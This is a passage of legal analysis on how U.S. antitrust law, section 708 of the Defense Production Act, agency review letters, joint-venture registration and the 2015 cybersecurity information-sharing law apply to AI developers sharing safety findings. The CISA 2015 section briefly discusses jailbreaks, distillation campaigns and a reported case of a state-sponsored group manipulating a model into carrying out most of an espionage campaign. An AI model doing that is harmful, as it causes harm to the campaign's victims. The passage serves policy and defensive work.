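### CAISI's agreements with developers

Public descriptions of CAISI's agreements mostly concern testing. According to Axios, the agreements allow evaluations before a model's release, assessments afterward and related research. The Commerce Department renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI action plan, and a spokesperson called the results "updated MOUs". A memorandum of understanding often records what the parties intend to do without creating duties a court would enforce. The name alone does not determine whether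 these agreements are enforceable, but a developer relying on a promise of confidentiality would want to know whether it could sue over a breach.

Other laws protect confidentiality regardless of the agreements' terms. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, exempts confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that this exemption applies at least when a company keeps the information private and the government has assured the company that it will do the same. A written assurance from CAISI would therefore help prevent competitors from obtaining a developer's test results through a records request.

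Contract terms that limit how the government may use a developer's results would do little about antitrust risk, but they might make the developer more willing to report. A developer may be happy for CAISI to use its results to improve tests, but not for another department to use them to justify restricting the model.

The most important term for antitrust is the one on whether CAISI may share one company's information with others. If the agreement forbids CAISI to tell B and C anything about A's model, there is almost no antitrust risk, but B and C get no warning. If the agreement promises A the other companies' results in return for A's own, it starts to look like an information exchange that runs through an agency. A better clause would let CAISI decide for itself whether to warn others, and require it to remove A's name, scores and launch date first.

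An agreement can also include an antitrust clause stating that the parties do not intend to coordinate prices, output or release dates, and that each developer will make its own decisions. The clause would not bind a court, but it would give the companies some evidence of what they agreed to.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Forum's March 2025 agreement creates more antitrust risk than an agreement with CAISI, because its parties are competitors. The Forum has published the categories of information its members share and some of the ways they have used it. But in late 2025, Felstead found very few public details about how the sharing works.

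Those details would help an outsider judge the risk. It matters whether a warning goes straight from one member to another or through the Forum's staff, and whether the recipient is allowed to pass it to the people who plan its products. It also matters whether members can use the information to train their models, and what happens to a member that breaks the rules.

If a private plaintiff sued over the exchange and the suit survived an early motion to dismiss, the companies would probably have to hand over the agreement and the records of what they shared. They should therefore write both assuming that a hostile lawyer will read them.

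### What the usual safeguards do

Companies in many industries use similar safeguards when they exchange information with competitors. The table applies them to A, B and C.

| Safeguard | Risk it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on purpose | B uses A's warning to plan its own products or prices | B's employees cannot forget what they have read |
| Antitrust counsel at meetings | A discussion of pathogens drifts toward launch dates | Conversations after the meeting |
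| An independent body that pools and anonymizes data | A company learns a particular competitor's results | With few participants, companies can often guess |
| Separation of recipients from product teams | The people who set prices and schedules see a competitor's data | The engineers who can fix the model may be on the product team |
| A ban on discussing prices, release plans and future computing power | The companies exchange their most sensitive information | Pressure to discuss these subjects anyway if the companies consider a joint delay |
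| A clause that leaves each company to choose its own response | The exchange turns into an agreement to delay | Similar decisions may still look coordinated |

Pooling works poorly in an industry with so few companies. Suppose an independent body tests the three models, scores them out of 100 and reports only the average, which is 50. B knows that its own score was 30, so the other two must add up to

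3 × 50 − 30 = 120.

If B has reason to think that C's model would score about 40, it can estimate that A's scored about 80. With ten participants and the same average, B would learn only that the other nine averaged about 52. With only three companies, it would be safer for the independent body to report only whether any model crossed a danger threshold.

Separation is difficult for a more practical reason, which is that the engineers who fix a model may need to see part of another company's warning. In mergers, companies often use a "clean team", a small group that can see the other side's confidential data but takes no part in pricing or sales. A frontier developer could do the same with biosecurity staff. B's clean team would read A's warning, test B's model and tell the engineers which kind of request the model should refuse, without showing them anything about A's model. This works less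 well when the fix requires the details of A's attack.

A lawyer at a meeting can stop a discussion and keep a record of what was said, but cannot make an unlawful agreement lawful. The oil companies in *Todd* met several times a year to discuss salary budgets. A competent antitrust lawyer would have objected, and the companies would have had to drop the subject or knowingly take the risk.

Safeguards also help at the last step of the rule of reason, when the plaintiff looks for a less restrictive alternative. If A left out its scores and B kept the warning from its sales staff, the plaintiff will find it harder to suggest one. The companies lose much of this advantage if they ignore their own rules, because the plaintiff can use those rules to show they understood the risk.

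None of these measures makes a joint 60-day hold safe. They help keep an information exchange from affecting competition, whereas the purpose of a hold is to keep products off the market.

### How section 708 works

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president wide powers over industry. Section 708 of the act lets the government bring competitors together to solve a national defense problem. The FTC describes the section as a limited antitrust exemption and gives the example of an agreement to provide ships to the Defense Department in a military emergency.

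The notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* show that Congress has changed the section several times. Before 2009, agreements had to concern preparedness programs and the expansion of production and supply. They now need only "help provide for the national defense", which makes the section easier to apply to AI security.

The process begins with a finding that there may be a direct threat to national defense or to the programs that prepare for it. The president can delegate sponsorship of an agreement only to a Senate-confirmed official, so the commerce secretary could sponsor one on AI testing. The companies can ask for an agreement but cannot start one themselves, because the antitrust defense covers only agreements that the president or a delegate initiates.

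Before consulting the companies, the sponsor must consult the attorney general and the FTC at least ten days in advance and get the attorney general's approval. The sponsor also needs formal rules for developing and carrying out agreements. If it has to write new rules, it must invite public comment and normally publish them at least 30 days before they take effect.

The companies then develop the agreement at meetings chaired by the sponsor, with representatives of the Justice Department and the FTC present. The sponsor must announce each meeting in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, at least seven days ahead. Anyone interested may attend unless the sponsor finds that the subject falls into a protected category, such as classified information or trade secrets. The attorney general and the FTC receive a full transcript, which the public can inspect except for material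 the law allows the government to withhold.

Before an agreement takes effect, the official sponsoring it must certify that it is necessary and send a copy to Congress. The attorney general must also find, after consulting the FTC's chair, that the purpose could not reasonably be achieved through a less anticompetitive agreement or without any agreement. That last finding could be a serious obstacle to a joint delay.

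The agreement can be fairly general, with one or more plans of action that document how to carry it out. Each plan needs the same approvals as the agreement. A federal employee must attend the meetings held to carry out the agreement, and participants must keep records and let the government inspect them. The participants must also be reasonably representative of their industry, so the largest developers could not simply leave out their smaller competitors.

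### What the defense covers

A company that follows these rules gains a defense to civil and criminal cases under federal antitrust law, including FTC cases over unfair methods of competition, and under similar state laws. The defense is broader than agency guidance because it also applies to lawsuits by customers and state attorneys general. It also covers the companies' conduct while they develop the agreement, before anyone has approved it.

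But the defense is an affirmative one, so the company must raise and prove it. According to the U.S. Code, the company must show that it followed the statute, the regulations and the terms of the agreement. Once the agreement is in force, the company must also show that the agreement or a plan of action covered its actions. The defense is available only if the president or a delegate authorized and actively supervised the agreement. It also fails if the plaintiff shows that the company acted for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws.

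Suppose an approved plan of action allows A, B and C to hold their models for 60 days, but they hold them for 75. They would have no defense for the last 15 days, and customers could seek triple damages for any loss in that period. The sponsor or the attorney general can also end or modify an agreement at any time. If the attorney general ended this one on day 40, the companies would have no protection for anything they did together afterward.

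Section 708 also gives a company a defense to a breach-of-contract claim if it broke the contract mainly because of something it did to carry out a voluntary agreement during an emergency. A developer that had promised a customer a new model by a certain date might need this defense, although it would still have to limit the customer's losses as far as it could.

An agreement or plan expires after five years, but the sponsor and the attorney general can extend it for another five if they repeat their certification and finding.

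### The pandemic agreement of 2020

Even in the COVID-19 pandemic, when the emergency was obvious, it took almost five months to get from a delegation of authority to a working agreement. President Trump delegated his powers under the section to the secretaries of health and homeland security on March 27, 2020. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, developed an agreement with makers and distributors of medical supplies, which took effect on August 17.

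That agreement set up general arrangements for companies to share information and coordinate the manufacture and distribution of supplies, but the companies still needed plans of action for particular products. The first plan, for masks, gowns and other protective equipment, took effect in December, more than eight months after the delegation and after the worst of the early shortages.

FEMA said that it may not have had enough trained staff to manage its powers under the Defense Production Act during the pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). CAISI has never run a voluntary agreement, so it could face a similar problem.

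The government turned to section 708 again in 2026, this time for munitions. Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026) quotes President Trump's finding, in a June 11 memo, that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense". Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy, said that voluntary agreements would let suppliers work together and "essentially collude". *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (Roque, 2026) reports that he had been pushing for this for nine months. The president's finding did not itself protect any company's conduct, and Cadenazzi's description was loose, because the legal defense covers only what the statute and an approved agreement allow.

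### Whether section 708 is still in force

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, but section 708 is one of the few permanent provisions (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025).

The rest of the act was close to expiring in early December 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding bill, moved the expiration date from September 30 to December 11. The bill became law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Congress has renewed parts of the act at least 53 times since 1950 but has let it lapse at least twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025.

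A lapse would leave section 708 in force but could weaken its protection, because the act's definition of "national defense" is not among the permanent provisions. That definition currently includes homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, which cover most of the dangers developers would want to discuss. Without it, a plaintiff could argue that "national defense" in section 708 has a narrower, more military meaning.

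The House's DPA Modernization Act would extend the expiring provisions to September 2031 and add public health emergencies to the definition, which would help in the pathogen case. It would also create a subcommittee to study how new technologies, possibly including AI and biotechnology, affect national defense. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but it had no Senate companion as of mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service.

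### Section 708 in the pathogen case

Suppose the commerce secretary decides to sponsor an agreement on the day A reports its results to CAISI. Even if the president makes the necessary finding and the attorney general approves the consultation at once, the required consultation and public notice could take

10 + 7 = 17 days

before the first meeting. The companies then have to write the agreement and a plan of action, and two officials have to approve both. If that took as long as it did in 2020, the companies' 60-day hold would be over months before they had any protection for it. The defense for developing an agreement would cover what they said at the official meetings, but probably not a decision to start the hold early.

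The statute has a faster route, but it doesn't fit this case. The president can let the sponsor skip the ten-day consultation if an agreement is needed because of an event that "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure". That could help after an AI-assisted attack on the power grid, but A's test results show only that an attack might become possible.

The companies would do better to have an agreement in place before anyone finds a dangerous capability. The commerce secretary could sponsor one for frontier developers in general, with a plan of action covering who may receive a warning, what it may contain and which official supervises the exchange. If A's tests later showed that its model could help with a pathogen, A could warn B and C that day. The attorney general could probably approve such a plan without much difficulty, because it need not mention prices or release dates.

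A plan for joint delays would be much harder to approve. The attorney general would have to explain why a common safety test, or separate decisions by each company, would not be enough. The administration dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", so it may not want to sponsor a coordinated slowdown. If it did sponsor one, section 708 could protect A, B and C from the kind of claim the plaintiffs make in *Buist*, which no ordinary safeguard can do.

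The section is also a poor fit for everyday contact between researchers. If someone at A noticed a new jailbreak and called a friend at B, no federal employee would be on the call. The companies might persuade a court that the plan of action covered the call and that the government was actively supervising such exchanges, but they would have the burden of proving it. They would do better to argue that a warning about a jailbreak reveals very little about A's business.

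## Agency guidance, review letters and registration

A voluntary agreement under section 708 needs a finding by the president and approval from the attorney general. Existing law also gives AI companies less demanding options, which are to rely on published guidance from the antitrust agencies, ask an agency about a particular plan, or register a joint venture with the government. None of these stops a customer or a state attorney general from suing. But a registered venture pays less if it loses, and a favorable answer from an agency makes a federal case much less likely.

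### The 2000 letter and the 2014 statement

In 2000, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that develops technology for the energy industry, asked the Justice Department whether energy companies could help each other protect their increasingly computerized and interconnected systems without raising antitrust problems. According to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's 2014 *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, EPRI proposed a program for exchanging best practices and information about cybersecurity vulnerabilities. The program might later cover attacks in real time, with information from governments, other industries and outside experts. Participants would discuss only physical and computer security, and would not discuss equipment prices or recommend particular vendors.

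The department replied that it did not intend to sue. It thought EPRI's bans on discussing prices, purchasing and future product innovation should be enough to avoid any threat to competition. It also thought competition might benefit, because companies that spent less on security could pass the savings on to consumers. In 1998, the department had reviewed plans to exchange ways to fix the Year 2000 computer bug. In one of its review letters, it warned that it would be concerned if companies used the work as a cover for exchanging prices or agreeing not to deal with certain suppliers.

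By 2014, the EPRI letter was still the department's only review of a cybersecurity exchange. The department and the FTC endorsed its reasoning in their joint statement and gave three reasons why sharing cyber threat information is unlikely to harm competition:

- **Purpose.** Companies that share this information are almost always trying to protect their networks.
- **Content.** The information is usually very technical, such as a string of data that identifies a piece of malware, or the network address an attack comes from. A competitor can use it to block the attack but learns nothing about the sender's prices or business plans.
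- **Effect.** The information covers a narrow subject and seems unlikely to help companies raise prices or reduce output, quality or innovation.

The agencies reassured companies only about "properly designed" exchanges, and they said that the analysis depends heavily on the facts. Companies that use an exchange as a cover for fixing prices or dividing markets can still face an antitrust case. The statement also deals only with sharing information, so it offers little comfort to companies that want to agree on a response.

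### Applying the same reasons to AI

In Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024), Tom Wheeler and Blair Levin proposed a similar statement for AI. They argued that AI safety information, like cyber threat information, is technical and very different from prices or business plans. This is true of some safety information, but not all.

Suppose developer A wants to send B and C a list of accounts that a foreign lab used for distillation. The agencies' three reasons all apply, because the list describes an attacker and helps the recipients block it. A's lawyers could rely on the 2014 statement with some confidence, provided none of the accounts belong to genuine customers.

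A jailbreak is a slightly harder case. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) argues that the 2014 statement does not adequately cover jailbreaks, data poisoning and other flaws in models, because it focuses on information such as malware signatures and network addresses. But EPRI planned to exchange vulnerabilities too, and the agencies endorsed that plan again in 2014. A's lawyers could reasonably argue that a jailbreak is also a vulnerability. The main difference is that a jailbreak is a flaw in the product A sells, so a competitor could mention it to A's customers.

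The reasoning is weakest for A's pathogen results, although they are technical and A has a good purpose in sharing them. The Justice Department relied partly on EPRI's ban on discussing future product innovation, and A would come close to breaking such a ban by sharing results for an unreleased model. A, B and C also sell to the same customers, whereas many power companies served separate territories.

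If A left out its scores and named only the dangerous task to test for, B and C would receive something more like a vulnerability report than a product preview.

### The guidelines the agencies withdrew

The agencies gave more general advice in their *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, published in 2000. Under the guidelines, if competitors combined their work in a way that made them more efficient, the agencies would apply the rule of reason even to restrictions that might otherwise be illegal per se, provided the restrictions were reasonably necessary to the project.

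The guidelines also created "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would presume lawful. One covered collaborations whose participants together had no more than 20 percent of the market. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. Felstead doubts that these zones would have helped frontier developers. If A, B and C each had 20 percent of the market, their combined share would be 60 percent, three times the limit.

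The agencies withdrew the guidelines on December 11, 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), they gave four reasons, including that the guidelines did not reflect decades of later case law and relied partly on outdated and withdrawn policy statements. They also said the guidelines failed to address rapidly changing technologies such as AI. They offered no replacement and told companies to consult the statutes and case law. The law firm Cadwalader notes that Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, dissented.

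The agencies said the withdrawal did not affect the 2014 cybersecurity statement. But that statement quotes the 2000 guidelines at length to explain how the agencies analyze information exchanges, and cites the health-care guidance they withdrew in 2023. Its conclusions about cyber threats still stand, but a lawyer extending them to AI now has less official reasoning to cite.

### The 2026 consultation

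On February 23, 2026, the agencies asked the public which topics, technologies and business models new guidance should cover, giving information sharing and algorithmic pricing as examples (docket ATR-2026-0001). In the Justice Department's announcement, Ferguson said that the previous administration had withdrawn the guidelines "entirely out of spite and resentment". The original deadline for comments was April 24, but several groups filed in late May.

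Many commenters asked for some protection for AI collaboration but disagreed about how far it should go. In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, made one of the more detailed proposals. He wants the agencies to say that they will not ordinarily challenge joint research or the development of technical and safety standards. He would also let companies collaborate on testing methods, categories for reporting incidents, and safeguards that stop models from producing dangerous content.

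Abbott would exclude naked agreements on price or output, restrictions unrelated to the project's purpose, and exchanges of sensitive information that the project doesn't need. His safe harbor would therefore probably cover a common pathogen test but not a standalone 60-day hold.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute asked for a broader safe harbor that would cover AI safety as well as security, including problems such as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). This breadth is a problem because developers compete on accuracy, and if they could freely exchange detailed results on hallucinations, they would learn a good deal about the quality of each other's products. The institute accepts that the agencies should tailor the safe harbor narrowly, and also wants them to update the 2014 statement.

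Other proposals cover collaboration in general or a wider range of technologies. The International Center for Law & Economics wants the agencies to restore the 20 percent safety zone and add a 25 percent zone for joint research. These zones would help smaller developers more than the market leaders. A technology trade group asked for an explicit safe harbor for early-stage technologies, including AI and advanced semiconductors, according to MLex's *DOJ, FTC should place safe harbors in US collaboration guidelines* (2026). Just Security lists RAND and the Council on Strategic Risks among the organizations that asked for guidance on AI security.

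The attorneys general of 11 states, including California and New York, and the District of Columbia signed a comment taking the opposite view. According to the law firm Wiley's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* (2026), they opposed exceptions for particular industries and wanted courts to look at the facts of each case. They also argued that using old or averaged data, or an intermediary, should not automatically make an information exchange safe. A federal safe harbor would not bind them, and their comment suggests that they would not follow one voluntarily.

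In April, the administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, but Just Security reported in August that the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security. In September, a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. There is no sign that the agencies had replaced the 2000 guidelines by mid-November. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in November in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but several were still asking for guidance.

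### Asking an agency in advance

Without waiting for new guidelines, developers can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, as EPRI did, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. The procedures are similar but differ in how far the agency commits itself.

| | Business review letter | FTC advisory opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Companies planning the conduct; the answer covers only those that join the request | Companies planning the conduct |
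| What they must disclose | All relevant facts and documents, including any oral understandings | All relevant facts and the names of the companies involved |
| What becomes public | The request and the answer, and usually the supporting material, unless the companies show good reason to withhold it | The request and the answer, with similar limits |
| Effect on the agency | The department states its present intention and remains free to sue | If the commission itself gives the opinion, it will not act against a company for relying on it in good faith before the commission withdraws it; a staff opinion does not bind the commission |
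| Effect on states and private plaintiffs | None | None |

The Justice Department can say that it does not intend to sue, say that it will sue, or decline to state its intentions. Felstead suggests that the third possibility may deter developers from asking, because they would have drawn attention to their plan and be no more certain about it than before. A favorable letter still has considerable practical value. According to the department's rules, the department has never brought a criminal case against a company for conduct it had cleared, provided the company had disclosed everything truthfully.

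One advisory opinion concerned a problem similar to distillation. In 2013, the FTC's staff considered a plan by money-transfer companies to keep a shared list of agents they had dropped, which would make it harder for a bad agent to move to a competitor. The staff concluded that the exchange was unlikely to harm competition and might help protect consumers. AI developers could make a similar argument for a shared list of fraudulent accounts, especially if each developer still decided for itself which accounts to close.

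Just Security says both procedures often take months, and one of the Chamber's experts asked for "prompt (!)" answers. But the agencies can move faster. In March 2020, they promised to answer requests related to COVID-19 within seven days of receiving all the information they needed. The Justice Department cleared a plan by five medical-supply distributors on April 4, more than four months before FEMA's voluntary agreement took effect.

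That July, the department also cleared a plan by six drug companies to share information about their capacity to make antibody treatments. The companies had agreed not to exchange prices or production costs. Capacity is normally sensitive information, so the decision shows that the department will sometimes let companies exchange it if the need is clear and they limit what they share. The department could offer AI developers the same procedure without a new law.

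Even seven days could be too long to wait if A has just discovered that its model can help with a pathogen. But A, B and C do not need a separate letter for each warning. The Justice Department cleared EPRI's whole program in advance, including the possible exchange of attack information in real time. The Frontier Model Forum could likewise ask about a standing plan for warnings. It would have to propose something new, because the department reviews only proposed conduct and the Forum's members have been sharing information since 2025. A plan to exchange pathogen results for unreleased models, or to discuss countermeasures to distillation, might qualify for review.

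No AI developer had requested a business review when Felstead wrote in November 2025, and there is no public sign that one has done so since. A request could have gone unreported, though, because the department normally publishes one only when it answers. The companies seem to prefer a broader solution, since they have asked for an exemption. They may also worry that a plaintiff would use a review request against them, as the *Buist* plaintiffs have used Amodei's request for a waiver. A review request would give a future plaintiff more evidence, because it would describe a joint plan in detail and name the companies.

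### Registering a joint venture

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits what private plaintiffs can recover, which agency guidance cannot do. Congress passed the original version in 1984, after supporters argued that the threat of antitrust suits was holding back American technology. Congress extended the act to joint production in 1993.

The act defines a joint venture broadly enough to include companies that work together to run experiments, to test prototypes or engineering techniques, or to collect and exchange research information. Felstead thinks this would cover AI developers that design safety tests together or exchange technical measures of how well a model resists attack. MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, has filed notices under the act since 2020, so the industry already has some experience with registration.

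A qualifying venture gets two kinds of protection:

- **A guaranteed test.** Courts must apply the rule of reason, under federal antitrust law and similar state laws. The companies do not have to register to get this protection.
- **Lower damages.** If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss, plus interest and legal costs. This applies only to conduct that the notice covers.

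The companies must file the notice within 90 days of signing a written agreement to form the venture. If A, B and C signed on March 1, they would have until May 30. The notice must identify the members and describe the venture's nature and objectives, and the companies must report later changes in membership. The government then publishes a general description in the Federal Register. It does not approve the venture, so the companies need not wait for permission to start work.

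In the earlier example of three companies that overcharged their customers, registration would cut C's bill from $90 million to $10 million, before interest and legal costs. Under the act, a defendant that wins can also recover its legal fees if the claim was frivolous or the plaintiff acted in bad faith, which discourages weak suits.

In 2004, Congress extended the act to organizations that develop technical standards, but not to the companies that take part in their work. If A, B and C agreed on a common pathogen test through such an organization, the organization could limit its own damages, but the companies would have to register their own venture to limit theirs.

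The act also doesn't protect companies that divide markets or exchange information about costs, prices or sales that the venture doesn't reasonably need. Nor does it cover agreements that restrict how members market or supply their products. A venture could therefore test three models for pathogen risks under the act, but a promise to keep those models off the market for 60 days would probably fall under the ordinary antitrust rules.

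### Felstead's proposal for pauses

Felstead wants Congress to amend the act to cover some pauses in development. Developers would have to show that a pause was linked to reducing a risk, such as a newly discovered weakness or an unexpected capability. The pause would have to be time-limited and agreed through a transparent process that others could review. He would define the triggers narrowly to prevent abuse.

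This change would spare A, B and C the per se rule, and also triple damages if they registered their venture. In the earlier hypothetical, where subscribers overpay because a better model arrives late, the award would fall from $180 million to $60 million. But the companies could still lose, because the act tells courts to consider "all relevant factors affecting competition", and under *Professional Engineers* public safety does not count as a benefit to competition. Unless Congress also told courts to consider safety, the companies would still have to justify keeping three products off the market on competitive grounds.

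Felstead also suggests changes the agencies could make themselves. They could issue new guidelines with a safe harbor for AI safety research, or publish a joint statement like the one in 2014. The Justice Department could also invite developers to apply for business reviews, which might reassure companies that fear attracting an investigation. He separately supports a new exemption modeled on CISA 2015.

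### Formal ventures and informal warnings

Just Security objects that AI security research moves too fast for these procedures, and that formal contracts are often impractical or unsuitable. The act's text partly supports this objection. Its definition of a joint venture is broad enough to include informal cooperation, but Felstead points out that the act guarantees the rule of reason only to companies making or performing a contract. The 90-day notice period also starts with a written agreement. If a researcher at one company calls a friend at another about a new jailbreak, and the companies have no contract, the act does not protect the call.

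The objection is weaker for companies that expect to exchange information regularly. They can sign one agreement, register it and then send warnings as problems arise. The Frontier Model Forum's members already have a sharing agreement, which shows that a contract need not prevent them from exchanging information about threats. Lawyers would still have to decide whether an unusual warning fell within the agreement and the notice, but they could settle most of the common cases in advance.

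A startup outside the Forum has a harder problem. Suppose it discovers a jailbreak that also works on models from A, B and C. It can send each of them a warning with little antitrust risk, because it asks for nothing in return. But if it wants their help finding a fix, the four companies may start exchanging details of unreleased models before anyone has drafted a contract.

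## The 2015 cybersecurity law and other earlier exemptions

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) could help the startup, because its antitrust exemption requires no contract, no notice to the government and no official on the call. If the jailbreak fits the act's definitions, the startup can ask A, B and C for help the same afternoon. But Congress wrote the act to address attacks on computer systems, so it doesn't cover much of what AI developers learn about safety risks. Congress has also let it lapse twice, and its latest extension runs only to December 11, 2026.

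### What companies may exchange

The exemption applies when two or more private entities, for cybersecurity purposes, exchange a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure", or help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat, according to the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*. Conduct that qualifies does not violate any antitrust law, including the FTC Act's ban on unfair methods of competition and state antitrust laws that are consistent with the federal ones. The exemption therefore also protects companies against antitrust suits by customers and state attorneys general, which the agencies' 2014 policy statement could not do.

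Most of the limits are in the definitions:

- A **cybersecurity threat** is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of that system or the information on it. Speech that the First Amendment protects does not count, and neither does an action that only breaks a consumer's terms of service.
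- A **cyber threat indicator** is information necessary to describe or identify certain things, such as a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, the harm an incident caused, or any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat.
- A **defensive measure** is something applied to an information system to detect, prevent or mitigate a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. It cannot be something that destroys or substantially harms another party's system without consent, so the act does not protect companies that hack their attackers.

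"Private entity" includes companies, nonprofits and individuals, but not foreign governments or organizations they control. The Frontier Model Forum and a startup outside it both qualify, and a researcher can act for either. The sender must first remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. The recipient must keep the material secure and respect any lawful limits the sender places on its use. For example, A could tell B that a warning is for B's security staff only, and B would have to comply even without a contract.

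The act still does not permit price-fixing, dividing markets, monopolizing or boycotts. It also does not let competitors exchange prices, costs, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning". The startup and its helpers could breach that last limit if they discussed the features and launch dates of unreleased models while working on a fix. Courts generally read antitrust exemptions narrowly and put the burden of proof on whoever claims one, so the companies should record why they needed each item of information.

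### Sharing with the government

A report to the government rarely needs an antitrust exemption, and the act protects it in other ways. Companies keep their trade-secret rights in the information they send, and the public can't obtain it through federal or state records requests. Agencies generally may not use it to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement actions. But they may use it to develop rules on protecting information systems and to respond to specific threats of death or serious harm.

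The act also protects companies from lawsuits over the sharing itself. To get that protection when reporting to the federal government, a company generally has to use a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security. The exceptions are follow-up messages and a company's talks with its own regulator. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and is not a regulator, so a developer that sent an indicator only to CAISI would probably not be protected.

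Some developers may value the limit on regulatory use more than the antitrust exemption, because the administration restricted two Anthropic models in 2026. But the limit covers only threat indicators and defensive measures, and most capability results are neither, so it gives little protection to a developer that reports what its model can do.

### The definitions applied to AI

The act does not specifically address AI, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* points out. Homeland Security's guidance on the act, updated in November 2025, does not mention AI either, according to the Center for a New American Security's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026). A developer's lawyers therefore have to work out for themselves how the 2015 wording applies to AI.

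The act covers many jailbreaks. For example, a prompt that makes an AI agent hand over another customer's files defeats a security control in the ordinary sense. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its model into carrying out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign. The group's method was part of an attack on the victims' computers, so Anthropic could have shared it as an attribute of a cybersecurity threat.

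The act less clearly covers a prompt that only makes a model explain how to grow a pathogen. It defines a security control as something that protects an information system or its information. A refusal to discuss pathogens protects people, and the model's computers still work normally after the jailbreak. A's lawyers could argue that a user who makes a model break its operator's rules has damaged the system's integrity, but they might lose. However, the same jailbreak often works on requests for malware too. In that case, A could share the technique to prevent cyberattacks, and B's fix would probably also block the pathogen requests.

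**Signs of a distillation campaign.** It is doubtful that the act covers signs of a distillation campaign, and the answer depends on how the attackers got in. If they used stolen passwords or hijacked accounts, the signs of that intrusion are threat indicators. If they opened thousands of accounts under false names and paid for each answer, they may have only broken the developer's terms of service. The act excludes only violations of consumer terms, so it might still cover accounts opened under a business contract. But the developer would have to explain how a paying user harmed the confidentiality of its system by asking questions and getting answers. It might argue that the answers revealed confidential details of how the model reasons, but that argument, though plausible, is untested.

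Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, thinks there is a good argument that the act's existing definitions cover much of what AI needs. But he told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the act would "absolutely" benefit from new definitions for things like distillation attacks. In the CNAS article, Daniel and two co-authors suggest that Congress explicitly protect the sharing of unusual query patterns and signs of coordinated extraction. Just Security treats the act as not covering current AI risks at all, which seems too pessimistic about stolen accounts and many jailbreaks.

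Sharing a list of suspicious accounts creates a second difficulty, because the act does not permit companies to exchange customer lists. A developer could reasonably argue that a fake account is not a customer. That argument would be weaker if the developer had sent competitors every account from a certain region and left them to find the fakes.

The 2015 act covers sharing information about software flaws that a model finds, but probably not information about the model's new ability to find them. If company A's model finds a hole in a widely used operating system, A can tell company B and work with B on a patch. The members of Project Glasswing can rely on the exemption for this kind of exchange. The exemption would not protect an agreement among them to exclude a particular competitor, because the act does not permit boycotts.

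A's finding that its model is unusually good at this work doesn't describe a vulnerability in anyone's system, and nobody has yet used the model to attack one. A could call the warning "assistance" that helps others prevent an attack, since defenders would know to patch faster. That argument works better for a short warning than for detailed scores. B could also learn from the scores how good A's next product is, so sharing them comes close to violating the ban on sharing competitive plans.

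**A biological capability result.** The act does not cover A's pathogen result, because the danger is to people's health and not to an information system. Officials may use threat indicators to respond to a specific biological threat, but that rule applies only to information that already qualifies under the act. If hackers tried to steal A's model, the act would let A send B the signs of the break-in, but it would not cover an explanation of why the model was worth stealing.

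### What is known of the law's effects

Most of the published figures concern Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service through which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency passes threat indicators between companies and government bodies by computer. The table uses figures from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the department's internal watchdog. (The "CISA" in its title is the agency.)

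| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

A few large contributors explain the biggest swings. Sharing collapsed in 2022 largely because one federal agency stopped contributing over unspecified security concerns, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*. It recovered in 2024 after a single cybersecurity company joined and added more than four million items to each of two collections. Without that company, the year's total would have been at most

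10.3 million − 8 million = 2.3 million.

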